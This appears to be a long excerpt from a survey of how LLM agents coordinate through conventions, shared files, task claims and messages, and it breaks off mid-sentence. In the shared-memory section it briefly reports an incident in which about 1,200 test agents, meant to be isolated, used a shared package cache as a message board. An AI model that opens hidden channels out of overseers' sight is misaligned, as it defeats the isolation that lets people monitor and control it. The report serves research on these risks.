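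Even a signal whose only purpose is to communicate fails if the agents don't agree on what it means. Hayler and colleagues tested this with a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to say which it is. A correct guess earns the team 10 and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light for free, or pay 5 to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. Both players can also opt out for a small reward. The light earns 10 if both players already agree on what it means, but if Bob has only an even chance of reading it correctly, the expected reward is zero. Removing the wall guarantees 5, so the light is the better choice only if Bob would read it correctly more than three times in four.

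Pairs of different language models scored well below 5 on average. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro recognised that neither code was better but still chose "on" for cat, while GPT-5.2 understood that the light was a signal and decided that "on" naturally meant dog. Models that wrote their whole strategy as a program had similar trouble. Some paired cat with "on" because they treated each as the first of its pair, while others read off and on as 0 and 1 and paired cat with "off". A rule based on alphabetical order could also fail across languages, since cat comes before dog in English but *Hund* comes before *Katze* in German.

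The models did worse when told that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of games without this information and in about 5% with it. In the remaining games, it switched on the light whichever animal it saw, which gave Bob no information. More capable models do not reliably do better. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe strategy in the original game, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

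### Choosing alike without contact

The robots that used the weather to choose a meeting place had agreed on that rule beforehand, but agents can sometimes coordinate without an agreement. Suppose two people have to name the same number between 1 and 100 without talking. They would match once in a hundred tries if they chose at random, but people often pick 1, 50 or 100 because those numbers stand out. The economist Thomas Schelling called such options focal points.

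In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models have focal points of their own. They gave more than 20 models 28 multiple-choice questions that researchers had previously asked people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each question came in three versions, which asked the model to choose any option, guess a partner's choice, or try to match a partner's choice. The models did not see each other's answers, and the order of the options varied.

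The researchers measured success with a coordination index, the chance that two randomly chosen players gave the same answer:

CI = Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of players and mⱼ is the number who chose option j. If six of ten players choose one option and four choose another, the index is (30 + 12) / 90, or about 0.47. Multiplying by the number of options makes scores easier to compare. With five options, random choice scores about 1, perfect agreement scores 5, and the six-to-four split scores 2.3.

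The table shows these adjusted scores for the version that asked players to match a partner. The "culture" columns come from a prompt that told the model to choose as a person from that city would.

| | People | Llama | Llama, culture | Qwen | Qwen, culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 1.85 | 2.24 | 2.59 | 1.92 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.66 | 2.14 | 2.31 |

These scores pool answers only within one family of models. When Aharon and colleagues pooled answers across families, people clearly outperformed the models in the Nottingham results. Similarity among models in the same family therefore explains part of their success. A mixed group of people and GPT-oss-120B also did worse than people alone, by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham.

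Models and people often chose different options. People asked to guess a partner's choice from the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000 mostly picked 2000, while many models picked 1979 because it is the only prime number. When the options were four American states and Ontario, people trying to match chose Florida. The models tended to choose whichever option came first, which works only if both players see the same order. Letting GPT-oss-120B reason for longer didn't help and sometimes hurt. Its explanations became more elaborate, but it often chose the first item in a shuffled list.

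### When thinking alike causes clashes

In a matching game, the coordination index measures success. If the agents have to take different jobs, it gives the chance that two of them clash. With ten jobs, random choice gives a 10% chance of a clash. If two copies of a model each have a 60% chance of picking one particular job and split the remaining 40% evenly among the other nine, the chance of a clash rises to about 38%.

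*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested copies of the same model that could not communicate, in games where they had to choose the same action and games where they had to choose different ones. The baseline was a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Several models did better than the baseline in most two-player games, especially when the copies had to choose the same action. Open-weight models did worse than the baseline in games that required different actions. Coordination was also much less reliable in larger teams.

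Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives an example from an early version of an experiment, in which 30 agents built on the same model came online together to create a computer game. Eighteen of them created a branch, a separate line of changes to the code, named "mvp-game-loop". By the formula above, two agents picked at random had at least a 35% chance of both having chosen that name. This suggests that many of the agents had settled on the same first job, although a shared name does not in itself mean they duplicated work.

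Agents that can talk to each other don't always avoid making similar choices and running into similar failures. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to work together and each build something impressive, more than half chose either a ray tracer, which renders images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though the agents could message each other.

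In another experiment, agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up background programs that retried about 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or one for roughly every 20,500 requests. Retrying quickly might help a single agent, but it floods the queue when every agent does it. Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs a better-behaved group would have got through, so we can't tell how many were lost to the flooding. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than these did, because they will have different histories and often different underlying models.

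Similarity can still help agents divide work if each one asks who should do a task. Identical agents that ask "Which room should I take?" will choose the same room, but if they ask "Which of us should take the kitchen?" they can all reach the same answer, provided they can tell each other apart. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* tested this with copies of a model that were in conflict over the same goal on a map. Each copy independently named the agent that should get the goal. All the copies involved named the same agent on the first try in 60.6% to 99.0% of conflicts, depending on the model. Teams also finished 0.28 to 2.76 steps sooner on average than when the goal always went to the lowest-numbered agent.

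Coordination was easier for these agents because they could see the whole map, had already exchanged one ranking of the goals, and knew the travel costs of each outcome. About four in five conflicts also involved only two agents. Position can serve the same purpose as a name, as Aharon and colleagues found in a game where two players separately decide who gets each disc on a board and lose points if they disagree. When GPT-oss-120B played with people, the combined score was 60.8, compared with 51.5 when both players were people. A simple program that gave each disc to the nearest player did slightly better, at 65.6.

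### Settling clashes before the task

A designer who can predict where agents will clash can give them a rule for it in advance. *Great Minds Think Alike*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, automates this with Contextual Tacit Communication, a method for agents that each see only part of their surroundings and send no messages during the task.

Before the task, a language model scores actions by their value to the whole team. An action may look good to one agent but be worth much less given its teammates' choices. The method uses the size of this difference to identify actions that are likely to conflict or duplicate work, and turns them into rules in plain language. During the task, each agent retrieves the rules that fit its current situation and adds them to its prompt.

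In the box example, both agents might rate the nearest room highly, although a second agent there adds almost nothing. A convention that breaks this tie gives the two agents different instructions, for example "When both agents start at the store, A takes the nearest room and B starts at the far end."

*Great Minds Think Alike* tested the method on three sets of cooperative tasks, VIKI, C-WAH and TDW-MAT, which include household jobs. The method improved cooperation over the baselines and used less computation at run time than methods that exchange messages. *LLawCo* (2026), which also learns rules for cooperation, raised success rates on TDW-MAT by an average of 6.8% over open-source systems whose agents communicate.

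Hayler and colleagues also tried giving agents much more general advice to avoid any strategy that relies on an arbitrary convention. Models given this advice in the cat-and-dog game consistently removed the wall and earned the safe 5. The advice reduced failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. It also made agents too cautious, as they kept choosing the safe option in games where they could have built up a convention as they played.

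These methods mainly move communication to before the task rather than remove it. The rules are messages in natural language, but one set can serve many tasks. If preparing the rules takes time F, retrieving and reading them takes r per task, and the messages they replace would take c per task, the time saved equals the preparation time after F / (c − r) tasks. With invented values of 100 minutes for F, 0.2 for r and 1 for c, that is 125 tasks. The rules can prevent only foreseen clashes, and B can't learn from them that A has just found the kitchen empty.

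## Can agents divide work through shared files alone?

A can use a shared file to tell B about something that comes up during a job, such as an empty kitchen, as long as B opens the file after A writes to it. Coding agents already share many kinds of files, such as code and lists of open tasks, so a team could in principle divide up a project without sending any messages, an idea much older than language models.

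### From termite nests to tuple space

The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the term stigmergy in 1959 to explain how termites rebuild a damaged nest. According to *A Brief History of Stigmergy* (Theraulaz and Bonabeau, 1999), a particular arrangement of building material prompts a termite to add to it, and the new arrangement prompts the same termite or another one to build further. The termites can therefore coordinate through the nest while mostly ignoring each other.

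Some solitary wasps also build by following cues, which can mislead them. One species builds a mud funnel over its nest hole in five stages, and each finished stage is the cue for the next. In 1978 a researcher named Smith made a hole in the neck of a partly built funnel. The wasp examined the damage several times, then built a second funnel on top of the first because the new hole matched the cue for starting one. The bare shelves in the box example are similarly ambiguous.

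Computer scientists began giving programs a shared medium in the 1970s. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) describes a program whose independent modules worked on the same spoken sentence. Each module could post a guess to a shared data structure called a blackboard and examine or revise the guesses already there.

The programming language Linda made the shared medium general-purpose. In Gelernter's *Generative Communication in Linda* (1985), programs communicate by leaving records, called tuples, in a common "tuple space". The operation *out* adds a tuple, *read* copies one and leaves it in place, and *in* removes one. A program can add a tuple and finish running before the program that will use it has started. Removal is all-or-nothing, so if two programs try to take the same tuple, only one gets it.

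This would be enough to divide the rooms in the box example. The designer puts eight tuples in the space, one per room, and A and B each take one whenever they are free. They can't both take the kitchen, so they don't need a convention or a message to avoid choosing the same room. But if A takes the kitchen tuple and then breaks down, the tuple is gone from the space while the boxes are still in the kitchen.

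### Claiming a task in CodeCRDT

*CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) applies the idea to language models that write one web application together. An "outliner" agent first writes a skeleton of the program with placeholders marked TODO, and up to five other agents then fill them in at the same time. These agents can see the growing document and a table of who has claimed which TODO, but they can't send each other messages.

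Each agent works on its own copy of the document and the table. The software keeps the copies in step with a conflict-free replicated data type, or CRDT, a data structure whose copies accept edits independently and become identical once every edit has reached every copy. Nobody has to wait for permission to write. The price is that two agents can claim the same TODO before either has seen the other's claim, so an agent takes a task in five steps:

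1. **Scan.** It looks for a TODO that has no owner.
2. **Claim.** It writes its own name in the owner field.
3. **Wait.** It pauses for 50 milliseconds (ms) while edits travel between the copies.
4. **Re-read.** It looks at the owner field again.
5. **Proceed.** If its own name is still there, it starts work. If not, it tries again.

When two agents write different names to claim the same TODO, every copy of the file eventually keeps the same name. Each write carries a counter value, and the higher value wins, with the agents' ID numbers breaking ties. If A and B claim a TODO at the same instant and this rule favours B, what happens next depends on how long an edit takes to reach the other agent.

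| Time | If edits take 30 ms | If edits take 200 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | A writes "A" and B writes "B" | A writes "A" and B writes "B" |
| 30 ms | Both copies show "B" | Each copy still shows its own agent's name |
| 50 ms | A sees "B" and gives up; B starts work | A sees "A" and B sees "B"; both start work |
| 200 ms | B is working alone | Both copies show "B", but A has already started |

Pugachev's proof that only one agent can win a TODO assumes that agents re-read the field after their copies match, but the reported delays don't support this. An update took 50 ms at the median and 200 ms at the 95th percentile, so about half arrive after the wait before re-reading ends. If two agents claim a TODO at the same instant, there is roughly an even chance that both go ahead.

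Agents may need to wait longer if they start at different times. Suppose every edit takes d ms to reach the other agent. B could claim the same TODO just before A's claim arrives, and B's claim would then take another d ms to reach A. If the rule favours B, A finds out only almost 2d ms after making its own claim. To be safe, A must therefore wait longer than twice the slowest delay plus any time B spends between scanning the file and writing its claim. For a delay of 200 ms, the wait must exceed 400 ms, and one update in twenty takes longer than 200 ms to arrive.

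Two agents that both think they have won the same claim may not both carry on for long, because they also watch each other's edits and are meant to back off when they find themselves in the same region of the document. Pugachev doesn't count double claims, so we can't tell how often they happened. Elsewhere the paper gives a synchronisation time below 10 ms, which would make a 50 ms wait more than long enough.

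The problem would also be easy to fix. The runs took about a minute on average, so waiting half a second per claim would add little time. Alternatively, the server that already handles all edits could give each TODO to only one agent, much as Linda gives each tuple to a single program.

### Faster on some tasks, slower on others

Pugachev tested the system with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on six small web applications. Each had 50 runs with agents working in parallel and 50 with the work done in sequence, for a total of 600 runs. Parallel runs took 68.9 seconds on average and sequential runs took 60.9, so working in parallel was 13.1% slower overall. The table shows how each parallel result differed from the sequential one.

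| Task | Coupling | Total time | Length of code | Time per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | Low | −21.1% | −11% | −11.4% |
| Markdown editor | Low | −7.2% | −12% | +5.8% |
| Registration form | Low | −7.1% | +10% | −15.3% |
| Dashboard | High | +29.1% | +98% | −34.8% |
| Pomodoro timer | High | +35.9% | +82% | −25.3% |
| Algorithm visualiser | High | +39.4% | +189% | −51.8% |

Parallel agents also wrote far more code on the three tasks where they were slower. Pugachev argues from the last column that coordination worked well, since parallel agents took less time per character on five of the six tasks. But a user wants a working application, and extra code doesn't always help produce one. If two agents each write their own version of the same function, the code gets longer and the time per character can fall, even though the second version is redundant.

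The extra code may also have been useful. Parallel runs scored 25% higher for performance but 7.7% lower for code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave these scores, and no human checked them. Pugachev leaves why parallel agents write more code to future work.

Coupling, the degree to which one part of a task depends on decisions made in another, seems to explain the results. Pugachev measures it as the share of TODOs that must read or change something another TODO set up. All three tasks with low coupling got faster, and all three with high coupling got slower.

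This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Pugachev judged coupling by inspecting the finished code and labelled two of the tasks inconsistently. The Markdown editor has low coupling in the task descriptions, but Pugachev later calls it highly coupled to explain why it was slower per character. Pugachev first describes the visualiser as highly coupled, then uses it as an example of independent components. The Markdown result is also based on fewer runs, because Pugachev removed 37 of its 100 response times as outliers.

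The rate of conflicts is unclear too. A CRDT guarantees that edits merge as text, so the reported zero merge failures follow from the design. A CRDT can't detect semantic conflicts, in which the merged text is inconsistent, for example because two agents declared the same variable. Pugachev inspected 60 runs and gives a rate of 5–10%, but in the same passage also gives 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones. An average of 20% and 80% can't be as low as 10%, so either these figures measure different things or one of them is wrong.

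The experiment compared parallel work with sequential work. No version let the agents send messages, and none hid their work from each other, so the results can't show whether agents coordinate better by observing each other's work or by sending messages. The outliner had also already divided the job into pieces, so the agents only had to settle who would take which piece.

### Writing a trace and looking for it

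CodeCRDT's agents knew they had teammates and received every change automatically. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents do with a shared store when nobody has told them it is shared. A July 2026 incident prompted the study. About 1,200 agents in OpenAI test environments that were meant to be isolated from one another had used a shared package cache as a message board.

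In each run, four agents shared one store, where they could list entry names, read entries and write them. The prompt described the store as a convenience attached to the agent's own workspace and mentioned no other agents. Two agents each had half of one calculation, and neither could finish it without a number that only the other could work out. The other two had short arithmetic problems that they could solve alone.

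In one run with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, agent 0 had to add up the digits of 861298 to get a value called C_B, and agent 2 had to add up the digits of 659838 to get C_A. Both had to report C_A × C_B.

| Step | Agent 0 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lists the store: empty | Lists the store: empty |
| 1 | Writes C_B = 34 | Writes C_A = 39 |
| 2 | Lists the store: sees C_A | Lists the store: sees C_B |
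| 3 | Reads C_A: 39 | Reads C_B: 34 |
| 4 | Lists the store again | Lists the store again |
| 5 | Submits 1326 | Submits 1326 |

The other two agents both happened to save an answer under the name "eighth_term", and agent 3's 77 replaced agent 1's 52. When agent 1 read the entry back, it noticed that 77 was wrong for its problem and submitted 52. Such collisions can look like coordination. In a version of the experiment with different wording, agents built on GPT-5 nano read another agent's value in 17 of 50 runs, but no pair solved its shared problem. Most of these reads happened because an agent looked up its own entry after another agent had overwritten it.

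To check that success depended on the shared store, Abrahamsson and colleagues gave each agent a private store instead and left the prompts and tools unchanged. Both GPT-6 Astra agents found the right answer in 49 of 50 runs with the shared store and in none with private stores. A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol and got 47 of 50 with the shared store and 0 of 50 with private ones.

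These agents wrote down their half of the calculation in all 50 runs in both conditions, because nothing in the prompt indicated whether anyone else could read it. They were apparently keeping notes for themselves, so the entries were traces rather than messages.

The original prompt told agents to "check your workspace again before submitting". Without those words, the number of runs in which any GPT-6 Astra agent read another's entry fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50 in both versions of the experiment. The next table shows where the exchange failed in the original version, with each row covering 100 agents that needed a partner's number.

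| Model | Told to check again? | Partner wrote an entry | Agent looked after that | Agent read the partner's number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| GPT-6 Astra | No | 29 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Yes | 50 | 35 | 34 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | No | 40 | 11 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Yes | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No | 11 | 2 | 1 |

All the agents listed the store at the start, when it was still empty. Without the instruction, GPT-6 Astra agents never listed it again. Of the 29 whose partner wrote something, 16 had already submitted an answer by then, and 13 were still working but didn't look. The two that read the number anyway guessed the entry's name from the task. The instruction also affected writing, since most GPT-6 Astra agents that weren't going to look again didn't save their number either. In the rebuilt version, the instruction made no difference to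 GPT-5.4 mini, but the software had discarded many of that model's runs because its replies were in the wrong format.

Claude Sonnet 5 instead failed because its agents rarely wrote anything down. When the researchers put the missing numbers in the store beforehand, its pairs succeeded in 48 of 50 runs. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had written nothing in 100 earlier runs, succeeded in all 50.

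A trace therefore works only if one agent writes it and another reads it afterward. Similarly, a claim on a task prevents duplicated work only if agent B reads the list after agent A has signed it. The two coding agents that submitted the same library improvement failed at this step. Whether agents write and read traces can depend on wording that seems unrelated to teamwork. Shared state is a communication channel even when nobody intended it to be, so operators should log who writes and reads each entry.

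### Sixteen agents and one compiler

Agents can interfere with each other in more ways on a real software project than on a short calculation. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026 by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. They produced 100,000 lines of code over two weeks, in nearly 2,000 sessions that cost just under $20,000. The compiler could build a working version of the Linux operating system.

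The agents had no messaging tool and no manager. Each worked on its own copy of the code and sent finished changes to a shared repository through Git, the standard software for tracking versions. To claim a task, an agent added a small text file, such as parse_if_statement.txt, to a folder called current_tasks. It removed the file when the work was done.

If two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second to choose another. Git rejects changes from an out-of-date copy, so the slower agent has to fetch the latest version, which includes the other agent's claim, before it can register its own. Neither agent has to guess how long to wait, as CodeCRDT's agents do, because a single repository determines which claim came first.

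The claims worked well while there were many separate things to fix. A compiler's test suite contains hundreds of independent tests, so each agent could pick a different failing test. Later, each agent took a different small open-source program and tried to get it to compile.

The agents then moved on to the Linux kernel, which is effectively one large test. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Claim files couldn't help much because the agents could see only one failure at a time and had nothing else to claim.

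Carlini solved this by changing what each agent could see. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection of the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then ran, the files compiled with the agents' compiler weren't the problem. If it failed, the agent could move more files to GCC until it narrowed down the cause. Different agents got different selections, so they found different bugs and could work in parallel again. They later had to search for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

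Some duplication remained because agents claimed tasks, not individual functions, so two agents with different tasks could still write the same helper function. Carlini assigned one agent to find and merge duplicate code. Merge conflicts were also frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them. The project had no comparison run without claim files or with messages, so it shows that a team of agents can build something large this way but not how much the claims helped.

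Claims also create bookkeeping. In a small project inspired by the same approach, kiankyars (2026) had six agents build a database engine of about 19,000 lines. Of the 154 changes they recorded, 84 (54.5%) only took, released or cleaned up claims. This share overstates the burden because it ignores how long each change takes. If an agent records one change to claim a task, one to do it and one to release it, two-thirds of the changes are bookkeeping, even if the work takes an hour and each claim a few seconds. The largest problem, according to kiankyars, was duplicated and drifting code. The agent meant to clean it up ran only at the end and stopped partway through.

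### The shared file that made twenty agents queue

The coding software company Cursor had a much worse experience with locks. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, 2026) describes agents of equal status that coordinated through one shared file. Each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. To stop two agents from claiming the same task, Cursor required an agent to lock the file before changing it.

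Agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it. Some failed while holding it, some tried to take a lock they already had, and others changed the file without locking it. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three (one to three in a later account by Lin). Further instructions in the prompt didn't solve the problem.

A short calculation shows how much a single lock can cost. Suppose each task requires an agent to hold the lock for L minutes and work without it for W minutes. One agent alone finishes a task every L + W minutes. However many agents there are, the team can't finish tasks faster than one every L minutes, because only one agent can hold the lock. The team can therefore do the work of at most

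(L + W) / L agents.

If an agent needs the lock for half a minute and then works for ten minutes without it, the limit is 21 agents, so a team of 20 would be fine. If Cursor's agents were slowed mainly by waiting for the lock, a limit of two or three means each agent held it for between a third and a half of its cycle. Carlini's claim files don't create this kind of queue, because a claim on one task blocks only the agents that want that task.

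Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) lists three standard fixes for duplicated work in a shared store: locking, versioning and partitioning. Cursor tried them in that order. With versioning, agents could read the file freely, but an update was rejected if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was simpler and more robust than locking, but it didn't remove the confusion. The agents also became too cautious, choosing small, safe changes to avoid interfering with each other, and none took responsibility for the hard parts of the project.

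Cursor succeeded by having separate agents divide up the work. *Towards self-driving codebases* (Lin, 2026) describes the final design, in which a planning agent breaks the goal into tasks and can create further planners for parts of it. The planners keep adding tasks during the work because Cursor had found that planning everything at the start made it hard to adjust to new problems. Each worker agent takes a task, completes it in its own copy of the code, and doesn't communicate with other workers. The system worked on a web browser for a week and peaked at about 1,000 recorded changes per hour.

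Cursor's system uses messages as well as shared files. When a worker finishes, it writes a report on what it did, what it found and any concerns it has, and the system delivers the report to the planner that set the task. That report is a message by the definition used so far. Cursor had removed most communication between workers but kept it between workers and planners.

Even with the job divided, agents sometimes converged on the same problem. When Cursor required the code to be free of errors before each change, a single typo could halt the whole system because many agents rushed to fix it and got in each other's way. Cursor decided to tolerate a small, steady rate of errors and have an agent clean up before release.

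### When the planners duplicate each other

Planners can do redundant work too. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) reports cases in which two planners, unaware of each other, had the same component built differently in different places. Cursor responded by having planners make design decisions themselves and check that no two branches of the plan would have to decide the same question. Planners that disagreed over the same files had to record their decisions in shared design documents. A separate agent took over resolving merge conflicts because workers tended to either overwrite the other change or abandon their own.

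In July 2026 Lin compared the old and new systems by having each rebuild the database SQLite from its 835-page manual. With the model Grok 4.5, the old system produced 54 packages of code, three of which were separate SQL packages, while the new one ended with nine. One file in the old run had 7,771 merge conflicts from 1,173 agents. In the new run, the file with the most conflicts had 47.

Total conflicts fell from more than 70,000 in under two hours in the old run to fewer than 1,000 in four hours in the new one. Much of that drop came from the new run making fewer changes. The old run recorded 68,000 changes in two hours, or roughly one conflict per change. If the new run kept up its early pace, which was about a seventieth of the old run's, it made about 1,900 changes in four hours and had up to one conflict for every two changes. Conflicts per change therefore improved much less than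 total conflicts did. The new run didn't make less progress, though. It passed 80% of a hidden test suite in four hours, while Cursor had to pause the old run.

Duplicated work made the finished product larger in runs that mixed two models. With Claude Fable 5 as planner and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker, both the old and new systems eventually passed every test, but the old one used 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908. Cursor changed many things at once, including its version-control software and review methods, so these results can't show how much any single fix contributed.

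One of the new rules combines a trace with a message. Agents had tended to avoid changing core code that other parts of the project depended on, even when it needed to change. Cursor now allows an agent to make such a change if it leaves a comment explaining why. Code that depended on the old version then fails to build, and the agents responsible for that code follow the error to the comment. The failed build shows them that something has changed, but they need the comment to learn why.

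## What can a message convey that observation cannot?

A teammate may be unable to see several things, including reasons like those Cursor's agents leave in comments. The table lists six, with examples from A and B's job.

| Content | Message from A | What B could learn by observing |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | "I'm taking the library next." | The same, once A's path makes it clear |
| Private fact | "The kitchen is empty." | The same, after walking to the kitchen |
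| Failed attempt | "I tried the attic ladder with a box and it won't hold." | Nothing, since A came down and left the attic as it was |
| Request | "Which room has the trolley?" | At most, that A seems to be looking for something |
| Commitment | "I'll stay out of the corridor until you've moved the wardrobe." | Only that A isn't in the corridor now |
| Reason | "Heavy boxes go at the bottom because the top shelf is weak." | How A stacked the boxes, but not whether to copy it |

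A message about intentions or private facts mostly saves time, because B could usually learn them by waiting or going to look. B can't learn the other four just by watching longer. If the ladder is still standing where it was, B will probably try it too.

### Facts, estimates and questions

An agent that has a useful fact can still send it in a form that makes it useless. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen give the example of two agents checking whether a customer received the right type of connector. One knows which type the customer ordered, and the other knows which type arrived. If two types are equally likely, each agent puts the chance of a match at 50%, whichever type it sees. Both stay at 50% if they exchange only these estimates, but they can settle the question by telling each other the types.

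Chu and Shen tested a longer version of this check with language models that couldn't see each other's information. Combining the agents' probability estimates gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while sharing the underlying facts gave it in all 60. Estimates were enough in a different task, where three agents each had an independent sensor reading from the same machine. Agents need to share the facts when those facts are informative only in combination. If B knows the width of the door, B can work out whether the wardrobe will fit from "The wardrobe is 90 cm wide", but not from "I doubt it will fit".

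A sender also has to know which facts the recipient needs. In another of Chu and Shen's tasks, one agent held a manual with 16 or 64 entries and the other knew which entry mattered. Their messages could total only 64 tokens, the units of text (often parts of words) that a language model reads and writes. The team answered 74 of 100 questions correctly when the first agent sent as much of the manual as would fit, and all 100 when the second agent asked for the entry it needed. Asking had no advantage once a more compact code let the whole manual fit into one message.

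### One word before acting

Messages about intentions should matter most when agents have to act at the same moment, because no agent can watch the others before choosing. Game theorists study this with the Stag Hunt. Hunting a stag brings the largest reward if the whole group joins in, while hunting a hare brings a smaller reward that doesn't depend on anyone else.

Madmoun and Lahlou (2026), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had four language models play this game with and without a chance to send one word beforehand. The published abstract reports that the word raised cooperation from 0% to 48.3%. A version posted online under the same title (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) reports a rise from 0% to 96.7% for groups of four different models. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain.

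In the online version, groups made up of two pairs from the same model family cooperated 52.2% of the time without communication and 100% of the time with a one-word message. This fits the earlier finding that similar models often make similar choices.

Talking about cooperation can also lower payoffs when players don't share a goal. In a second game, players contributed to a common pot and could pay to punish one another. Messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered the average payoff from 184 to 128, because others exploited and punished players who announced that they would cooperate. When contributions earned a larger return, messages raised both contributions and payoffs.

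### How a message reaches an agent

Software can push a message into an agent's input automatically. *AsymPuzl* (Cadet, Koh and Chin, 2025), for example, puts the whole message history into each agent's prompt at every turn. The alternative is a message board or shared file that the agent must choose to open.

An agent can't miss a pushed message, but it has to process every one, relevant or not. A message board lets agents read only when they need to but, as with the shared stores described earlier, they may check it too early or not at all. Neither method interrupts a model that is already writing a reply or waiting for a tool. If B has just started a twenty-minute test, B normally won't read A's warning not to run it until the test ends.

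### Five agents and the same hidden functions

*Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, a message-board study by Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, shows how much the timing of messages can matter. In each run, five copies of one model each had to learn eight hidden mathematical functions, each of which turned six input values into one output. An agent could choose inputs and see the outputs a limited number of times per function. It then submitted a program to predict the outputs for 4,096 new inputs.

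The agents worked in private workspaces and couldn't observe one another's work, so they could communicate only through messages on the board. The prompt mentioned the board in one sentence but didn't mention other agents or ask for cooperation.

The score for each function was

1 / (1 + MSE),

where MSE is the mean squared error of the predictions. Perfect predictions score 1, and always predicting zero scores about 0.5.

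In the main comparison, all five agents had the same eight functions, but nobody told them so. Each agent could query each function eight times, so by sharing results they could have worked from up to 40 data points per function instead of 8. The table shows averages over ten runs for seven of the 13 models.

| Model | Score without board | Gain with board | Messages per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.629 | +0.314 | 28.5 |
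| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.652 | +0.113 | 27.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.679 | +0.104 | 35.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.582 | +0.023 | 7.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.617 | +0.012 | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.577 | +0.001 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.583 | 0.000 | 8.2 |

Argon rose from 0.629 to 0.943, which corresponds to a fall in mean squared error from roughly 0.59 to 0.06. It posted about as many messages as Sol but gained nearly three times as much, so the number of messages can't explain the difference.

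Argon's agents planned before they used their queries. In a run that Eichhorn and colleagues traced, one agent asked the others to "please HOLD your queries". The others waited for its first results, then tested points that complemented one another's. The agents also divided the modelling. One suggested which inputs interacted, two built models of those interactions, and another combined their work with the pooled data.

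In an Astra run with the same functions, the agents first shared results after using seven of their eight queries per function. The pooled data still helped, but each agent had only one query per function left to plan. Fable's agents typically checked the board while it was empty, worked alone and posted a summary at the end. Only 4% of them read a teammate's message when they had eight queries per function, and none did when they had 16 or 32.

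Early planning is a plausible explanation for Argon's lead, but the evidence for it is a few traced runs and another model's labels for the messages. Eichhorn and colleagues recorded which messages agents opened, but not whether they used them. A log that automatically showed every agent's queries and results might have given Astra much of its gain without any messages. The log couldn't have replaced the request to hold queries, because there were few or no results to see at that point.

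Eichhorn and colleagues also varied the number of queries per function (4, 8, 16 or 32) and the number of functions that the agents shared (0, 4 or 8). Sol and Astra gained most with 8 or 16 queries. With only four, they often asked for general advice instead of specific data and rarely noticed that they had the same functions. With 32, the gains largely disappeared, and some agents wrote that they had enough data to work alone.

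Reading a message helped agents find out whether sending more was worthwhile. With 16 queries, groups of Sol agents posted about 3.5 messages before first reading a teammate's, whether or not they shared functions. Afterwards they posted 7.7 more if they shared no functions and 31.8 more if they shared all eight. In one run without shared functions, an agent compared its values with a teammate's, reported that they didn't match and stopped posting.

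### Passing on partial progress

Agents can also benefit from messages on tasks that one agent could in principle finish alone. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) compared teams' results with the best result from the same number of independent agents. Team members worked in separate folders but shared log files, where they recorded findings, scores and failed ideas. They could also read and build on each other's work, so the study compares agents that had both messages and observation with agents that had neither.

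The first test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rarely solves these games. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra solve them easily, which would leave little room for a team to improve.

| Agents | Games solved by a team | Games solved by at least one independent agent | Independent agents needed to match the team |
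|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6% | 1.4% | 13 |
| 5 | 8.0% | 2.2% | 33 |

A few games account for these gains. In one, LP85, none of 64 agents working alone succeeded, while teams of five succeeded in 65% of runs. Teams of five never solved 21 of the 25 games. In seven games, they got less far on average than the best of five independent agents, by at most 0.85 of a level.

Park and colleagues explain the advantage with a simple model. Suppose a task has m stages and agent i would need time Xᵢⱼ to finish stage j. The time to finish is then

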